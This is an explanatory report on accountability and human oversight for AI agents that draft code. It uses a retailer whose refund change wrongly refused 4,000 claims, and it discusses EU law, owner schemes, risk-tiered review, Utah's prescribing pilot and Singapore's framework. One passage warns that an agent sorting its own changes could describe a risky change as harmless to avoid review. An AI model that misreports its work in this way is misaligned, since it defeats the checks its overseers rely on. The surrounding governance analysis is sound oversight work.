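The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs, and the strictest concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

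These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs in order to answer for a draft. The articles do not mention time, although "support" might include it, and they set no minimum share of errors that the people in charge must catch. They place part of the burden on firms, so if a reviewer had neither the training nor the authority to stop a faulty decision, the deployer would have broken the rule even if the reviewer had also been careless.

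As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that this regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

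Even after those dates, the Act would probably not cover the refund case, because deciding refunds is not among the listed uses. It would cover a bank that used an AI system to judge whether people could repay a loan. Article 86 could also give the bank's customers a right to a clear explanation of the part the high-risk system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer owes this explanation whether or not anyone was at fault, so Article 86 comes closer than the rest of the Act to requiring an answer.

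### The EU's liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault.

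Proving a defect in software is difficult when the manufacturer has all the evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can require it in an understandable form. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, notes that courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the evidence. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

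Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will cover only products that reach the market from then on. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had still not published a draft law, although the government said it would meet the deadline. The United Kingdom may adopt similar rules. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

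The directive would not help the retailer's customers. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists the damage the directive covers: death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. A wrongly refused refund is none of these, so customers would have to rely on their contract with the retailer or on consumer law. The retailer couldn't use the directive against the provider either, because only individuals can claim under it.

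The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depended on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend largely on national law, and a court may have to work out case by case what went wrong and who should bear responsibility.

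### Why compensation may come without an answer

Courts award damages to compensate for a loss. Once the defendant has paid, the case is usually over, whether or not anyone has explained what happened. Most disputes settle before then. If the retailer paid the 4,000 refunds with interest, most customers would have nothing left to sue for, and no judge would ask why the code used the order date.

Rules that make compensation easier to get can make explanations rarer. Under a fault-based rule, a careful company has a reason to describe what it did, because the description may win the case. Strict liability removes this reason, since care is no defence. It does so for the claimant's benefit, because someone injured by a faulty program should not have to understand the program to recover their medical costs.

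Strict liability removes the need for a company to explain its conduct, and disclosure orders only partly restore it. A company can refuse to disclose its records, accept the presumption that its product was defective, and pay. If it complies, the claimant's lawyers receive documents that may show which line of code failed, but may not record why a reviewer thought a quick look was enough. The documents also don't show that anyone at the company accepts that the customer was wronged.

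The prospect of paying can also discourage people from answering, because lawyers often advise clients to admit nothing. Some legislatures have tried to reduce this effect. British Columbia, where Moffatt brought the claim against Air Canada, passed a law in 2006 that prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, though it does not require companies to apologize.

The party that pays may also know little about what happened. An insurer can cover the cost of the refunds without speaking to the engineer, who may never learn that customers complained. By contrast, a contributor to LLVM has to answer detailed questions about a change but doesn't promise to compensate anyone if it fails, and a Linux reviewer disclaims any guarantee.

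Liability still gives firms a reason to find out what went wrong, since the same mistake could cost them again. But a firm can keep what it finds to itself. For customers to get an explanation as well as their money, the retailer would probably have to require itself to give one and decide in advance who would do it.

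## Ways to assign responsibility for AI-drafted changes

If the retailer wants customers to get an explanation when a change goes wrong, it has to choose in advance who will give it. It could choose the engineer, the product manager or the head of payments, or it could answer as a company without naming anyone. It also has to decide how much checking each kind of change needs, because people can't answer well for checks they had no time to make.

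### Five tests

We can judge any choice by asking five questions about the person who would have to answer:

1. Can they give reasons for the decision they answer for?
2. Did they have the power to prevent the failure?
3. Can the people affected find them?
4. Do they have an incentive to improve the process?
5. Can they do the job in the time available?

These tests protect different people. A customer who was refused a refund needs someone easy to find who can give reasons. The person who answers needs power and time, or they end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. The incentive to improve mainly protects future customers.

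A choice can therefore suit one group and fail another. If the retailer put a complaints manager's phone number on its website, customers could easily find that person and might get a good explanation, but the manager could not have stopped the change and can't stop the next one.

### The reviewer answers for everything approved

Making the reviewer who approves a draft responsible for it is simple, because the platform already shows whose account approved it. It also gives reviewers a reason to read carefully. The LLVM Project Council took this approach with its Bazel repair bot, saying that the relevant reviewers accept responsibility.

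At the retailer, the engineer would have to answer for all 4,000 refusals. She can say why she approved the draft, but not why the code counted from the order date. She could have refused this draft, but she did not choose how many drafts she received or decide that one approval was enough. With 50 drafts a day, she also fails the test of having enough time to review them. She may respond by reading more slowly or refusing more drafts, which would improve her own reviews but would not change how the agents work or who else checks their drafts.

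The retailer could copy LLVM's arrangement only if its reviewers controlled how much work they took on.

### The person who set the task answers

Linux and LLVM use a stricter version of this scheme, in which the person who submits a change must also have read it. About a quarter of the business leaders in the Wharton survey chose the employee using the AI. At the retailer, that employee may never have seen the code.

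The best argument for this scheme is that people who must answer for every change they start have a reason to start only as many as they can check. Agents make it easy to start a change and leave the harder work of checking it to somebody else. The product manager also knew that the 30 days ran from delivery, which the engineer may not have known. She could have put an example in the task, such as a parcel that arrived three weeks after the order, and asked to see how the new code handled it.

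However, she had less power over the result than the engineer did. Her instruction was correct, and she may not have been able to read the line that broke it. If she had to answer for the refusals, she could explain what she had asked for but not why the retailer accepted something else.

The retailer could deal with this by requiring anyone who sets a task either to read the result or to run it on agreed examples. Requiring them to read it would stop people who can't program from using coding agents on their own, and enabling them to do so is one of the main reasons for buying the agents. Requiring them to run examples is less restrictive and would probably have caught this error, if someone had thought to include a late parcel.

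### The process owner answers for the agent's authority

Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the finance software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her scheme, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that decision, while an employee who reviews a single case answers only for what they can actually decide.

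Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose a similar role for small and medium-sized companies. A process owner sets the agent's purpose and limits, the standard its work must meet, and the cases it must pass to a person. A one-page charter records these choices along with the owner's name, the actions the agent may not take, and the procedure for shutting it down. Their position paper reports no trial of the idea.

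The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" stays accountable for using the system responsibly and ensuring suitable human oversight. The team that built the system is responsible for its design and monitoring, and specialists check each draft for accuracy before anyone relies on it.

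At the retailer, the head of payments would have to explain why agents could edit refund code with a single approval. The engineer would have to explain her approval if she had the time and information to judge the draft. The head of payments can change the approval rule, and has a strong reason to do so after a weekend like this one. Setting up one process well also takes less time than reviewing 50 drafts a day.

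It is hard to tell what the engineer was "genuinely able" to decide. The head of payments looks better if the engineer had plenty of time, while the engineer looks better if she had none. Someone outside the dispute should therefore settle the question, using evidence such as the number of drafts in the engineer's queue that Friday.

Both of them may also have good answers. The head of payments might show that the process was sensible, and the engineer might show that she could not have found the fault. Customers would then hear why the retailer took the risk, but nobody would answer for the choice of the order date. Himmelreich accepts the same limit for the commander who sends out a drone.

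### Low-risk changes pass under a standing policy

Some firms let certain changes through with no individual review. A named owner writes the policy that defines which changes qualify and answers for it, much as Framer's chief technology officer agreed to accept the risk of its automatic approvals. Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that handles narrowly defined standard cases on its own and passes every deviation to a person. They recommend this only after a firm has stable measurements of the agent's performance.

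This arrangement accurately records who checked what. If nobody is going to read a spelling correction properly, recording that nobody read it is better than collecting a meaningless approval. It also frees time to review more dangerous changes, which reduced the number of missed faults in the earlier calculation.

The result in the refund case depends on how the policy classifies changes by risk. A new limit on refund claims might take only a few lines of code. If the policy treats short changes as low-risk, the draft goes live without anyone seeing it, and the head of payments has to explain why the policy allowed that. If the policy treats all refund code as high-risk, the draft goes to the engineer, who has fewer trivial changes to read because low-risk ones skip review.

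### Only the organisation answers

Air Canada answered to Jake Moffatt in this way, as a single organisation. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data company Archive360, told ITPro that the organisation using an agent must be accountable for how it is used, and can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. A firm could go further than Caviston did by adopting a rule that its employees answer for nothing, and buy insurance against the cost.

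Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Under this scheme, customers know whom to contact, the retailer can afford to compensate them, and no junior employee takes the blame. Staff who aren't afraid of blame may also report mistakes sooner.

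But it gives the retailer only a weak incentive to improve. The retailer already owed the 4,000 refunds, so paying them late costs it little more than interest and staff time, and it gains whenever a customer gives up without complaining. Higher insurance premiums would not strengthen the incentive much, because insurance doesn't normally cover money that a firm already owed. The incentive is stronger in medicine, where a mistake can injure someone and lead to a large claim.

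The retailer also depends on its staff to give reasons. If no employee has a duty to explain, a customer who asks why the code used the order date may receive a refund and a standard apology but no explanation.

The table shows how the schemes do on the five tests.

| Who answers | Reasons | Power | Easy to find | Incentive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, for everything she approves | For the approval | Over this draft only | Only for colleagues | To read more carefully | Not with 50 drafts a day |
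| Product manager | For the instruction | Over the instruction only | Only for colleagues | To start fewer changes and describe them better | Yes |
| Head of payments for the agents' authority, engineer for what she could decide | For both decisions | Yes | If the retailer publishes a contact | Strong | Yes, unless the owner has too many processes |
| Head of payments, under a standing policy | For how the policy sorts changes | Yes | If the retailer publishes a contact | Strong | Yes |
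| Retailer alone | Only through its staff | Yes | Yes | Weak for refunds | Yes |

The process-owner scheme works best, and the retailer can combine it with parts of the others. The retailer can be responsible for repaying customers and replying to them, while the head of payments is responsible for explaining the process to the board. That process can include a standing policy for low-risk changes. The product manager can still answer for the instruction and the engineer for her approval. The retailer would only have to drop the idea that approving a draft makes the engineer answerable for everything that follows.

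### Matching review to risk

Whoever owns the process has to decide which changes need a careful review. Three things matter most: how much harm a fault could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon someone would notice. A rough formula shows how they fit together:

benefit of review = share of faults that review catches × chance of a fault × (harm per day × days until someone fixes it + harm that nobody can undo)

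Suppose, as before, that 5% of drafts are faulty and that careful reading catches 70% of faults. Suppose also that a 15-minute review costs $15, and that each wrongly refused refund costs the retailer and the customer together $5 in time and trouble. The 4,000 refusals over the weekend then did $20,000 of harm. Reviewing such a change prevents an expected 0.7 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $700, of harm, which is far more than the $15 the review costs.

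A mistake in a change to a help page might do $20 of harm a day. If a customer would point it out within a day, reviewing the change is worth only 70 cents. If nobody would notice it for 60 days, the harm would reach $1,200 and the review would be worth $42. Whether a review is justified can therefore depend on how long the mistake would go unnoticed.

Customers are much more likely to complain about a refund wrongly refused than one wrongly paid. A fault that approved invalid claims could therefore run unnoticed for months, and the retailer would find it hard to get the money back. The retailer should probably review changes that loosen the refund rule at least as carefully as changes that tighten it.

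In practice, firms sort changes into a few levels instead of calculating a figure for each one. IMDA reports that Dayos, a business software company, did this before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Level | Share of requests | Examples | What people do |
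|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The employee who asked confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix before it runs |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to the live product, security changes | People do the work themselves |

Under these levels, the agent could not have put the refund change into the live product. The question about whether people can review each step needs care, because if nobody can realistically check a type of work, that is a reason to give an agent less freedom with it, not more.

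Research papers propose similar levels. Farrag and Saber describe a scheme by Kang that assigns each code-writing task to one of three levels of oversight and lists the evidence an auditor would need at each. Koch and Wellbrock use six levels, from no automation to full autonomy. They recommend the middle of the range, from agents that prepare decisions for people to agents that handle standard cases under supervision. They would keep early projects away from hiring decisions, large payments and legal commitments.

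The agent that wrote the draft is a poor choice to do the sorting. A fixed rule based on which part of the product a change affects is cruder than an AI system's judgement of risk, but the agent can't avoid it by describing the change differently. If the retailer's platform required two approvals for any change to refund code, the rule would apply even if the agent described the change as harmless. IMDA's advice for high-risk actions similarly favours controls built into the system over instructions in the agent's prompt.

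### Utah's acne prescriptions

A firm can also start with heavy oversight and loosen it as evidence builds. Since 5 October 2026, Utah has allowed Nolla Health's app to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their face and enter their medical history, and the app rates the acne and chooses a treatment. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

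Acne creams do well on all three measures of risk. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients will notice and can usually end by stopping the treatment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state generally becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. The app must turn away or refer to a physician anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office calls these exclusions "hard stops".

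The pilot has three stages. HealthDay gives the patient numbers, and the office describes the reviews.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Who can answer for a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | The two physicians, for approving it |
| 2 | Next 400 | Physicians review every prescription afterwards, once a week | Nolla and the overseeing physician, for letting the app send it; the reviewer, for anything missed afterwards |
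| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month | Nolla and the overseeing physician, for how the system runs; the reviewer, for sampled cases only |

Nolla answers for its system throughout. The office says it will hold participating companies responsible, and it bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. They must also insure against the risks of AI-initiated care or set aside their own funds to cover them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the agreement does not shield the company or its clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care.

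A licensed physician is also the prescriber of record for every prescription, although at the later stages no person writes it or approves it in advance. For its separate refill pilots, the office says that a physician approves each refill directly or through a protocol set for the AI system. This is the standing-policy scheme with a doctor as the named owner. A physician who wrote the protocol, sees the results and can suspend the app has decisions of their own to answer for, but one who only lends a name and licence number would be in much the same position as the engineer with 50 drafts.

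To move up a stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. An app that sometimes misses hard stops could still meet the second condition, because 100 patients may include few who should trigger one. If 20 of them should, and the app misses one such case in 20 on average, it would still catch all 20 about 36% of the time.

The monthly samples are even worse at finding rare errors. If the app issued 500 prescriptions in a month and 5 were wrong, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 41% of the time. The state therefore requires other checks. A physician must immediately review any reported adverse event, and patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. Nolla must report a serious failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

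Some doctors oppose the whole approach. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, and doubted that they could meet the standards that apply to humans. Utah's medical licensing board had earlier protested against Doctronic's refill pilot, but the state kept it running. Nolla met the board before starting its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews, so that physician's job does not depend only on the company.

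The state also changed a rule in the Doctronic pilot in a way that firms with coding agents could copy. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately, because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Similarly, an agent that has made hundreds of harmless changes to help pages has not shown that it can edit refund code. The retailer let agents edit that code with one approval from the start. It could have required two approvals for the first 100 changes and counted how often the reviewers found a fault.

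### What Singapore asks of organisations

Singapore's IMDA framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains. Josephine Teo, the country's digital development minister, announced the first version at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented.

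IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make people "meaningfully accountable", put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. It suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. An organisation that buys an agent should check how its contract with the provider divides their obligations, and reconsider using the agent if the gaps are too large.

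This division shows who should do each job, but it leaves the retailer to decide who would answer to a customer after a failure. IMDA does say that organisations should give users enough information to hold the organisations accountable. For the retailer, this could mean telling customers that an automated system refused their claim and giving them contact details for someone who can look into it.

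IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch everything agents do, and asks organisations to decide when a person must approve an agent's action. These checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour by the agent. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and for the most dangerous actions the person may have to write down their reasons before deciding. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

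The people who approve changes also need the expertise to judge them. IMDA gives the example of someone who uses an agent to write software but lacks the engineering knowledge to review it. The retailer's product manager could be in this position.

IMDA also recommends auditing the approvals themselves, and it lists a reviewer who rarely rejects or changes anything as a warning sign. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make told ITPro that a 99% approval rate probably means a rubber stamp. A rate that high is a good reason to investigate but a poor test by itself, because it also depends on how many drafts are faulty. If 5% of drafts are faulty and careful reviewers catch 70% of the faults, they will approve 96.5% of drafts. If the agents improve until only 1% of drafts are faulty, equally careful reviewers will approve 99.3%. Auditors can distinguish careful reviewers from rubber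 stamps by slipping known faults into the queue, because careful reviewers will still catch most of them.

### Whether a named owner becomes a scapegoat

Hvizdalova would require every important AI process to have a named owner. One objection is that the firm can use the owner as a scapegoat. After a serious failure, people want to punish someone, and the firm can dismiss the owner and stop investigating. For example, the head of payments might lose their job while the board that demanded faster changes keeps the savings. A firm could also name someone junior as the owner.

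Firms already use reviewers as liability buffers in this way. Wilczek makes the same point about businesses that Green made about government agencies. She says employees who face a long queue of recommendations with little explanation will "just click through" and then take the blame for decisions that the system had in effect already made.

The usual reply is that a firm that names an owner must also give that person authority. According to ITPro, the owner must be able to change the process, or suspend it when the agent causes problems. The head of payments would need to be able to stop agents from changing refund code at short notice, without first persuading the product team.

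People with authority also need the means to use it. Farrag and Saber cite work by Romanchuk and Bondar on a "responsibility vacuum", in which a decision is made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to judge it. They use the term "ritual review" for approvals that no longer depend on what the reviewer understands. An owner in charge of 200 automated processes may likewise have the right to stop any of them but not know which one is going wrong.

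The retailer could therefore let the owner refuse the role, or ask in writing for what the role requires. If the head of payments asks for a second reviewer and the finance director refuses, the refusal should be recorded, and the finance director should have to explain it after a failure. This would make the owner a less convenient scapegoat, because whoever withheld the money would have to answer questions about the process. It also fits Kiener's account, in which naming one person to answer first does not excuse anyone else from answering.

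Leaving the owner's name out would not prevent scapegoating either. Nyilasy and colleagues found that even when people don't know who made a mistake, they shift responsibility towards the human who worked with the AI system. If the retailer names nobody, the engineer's name is still on the approval, and she has less power than the head of payments to defend herself or fix the process.

The reply does not answer the objection when the owner's authority is only formal. A head of payments who is allowed to suspend the agents, but knows that doing so would end their career, is not much freer than the engineer. The retailer can check whether the authority is real by looking at what happened the last time an owner stopped a process. If no owner ever has, it could ask them to practise by switching off the refund agents for a day and seeing who objects.
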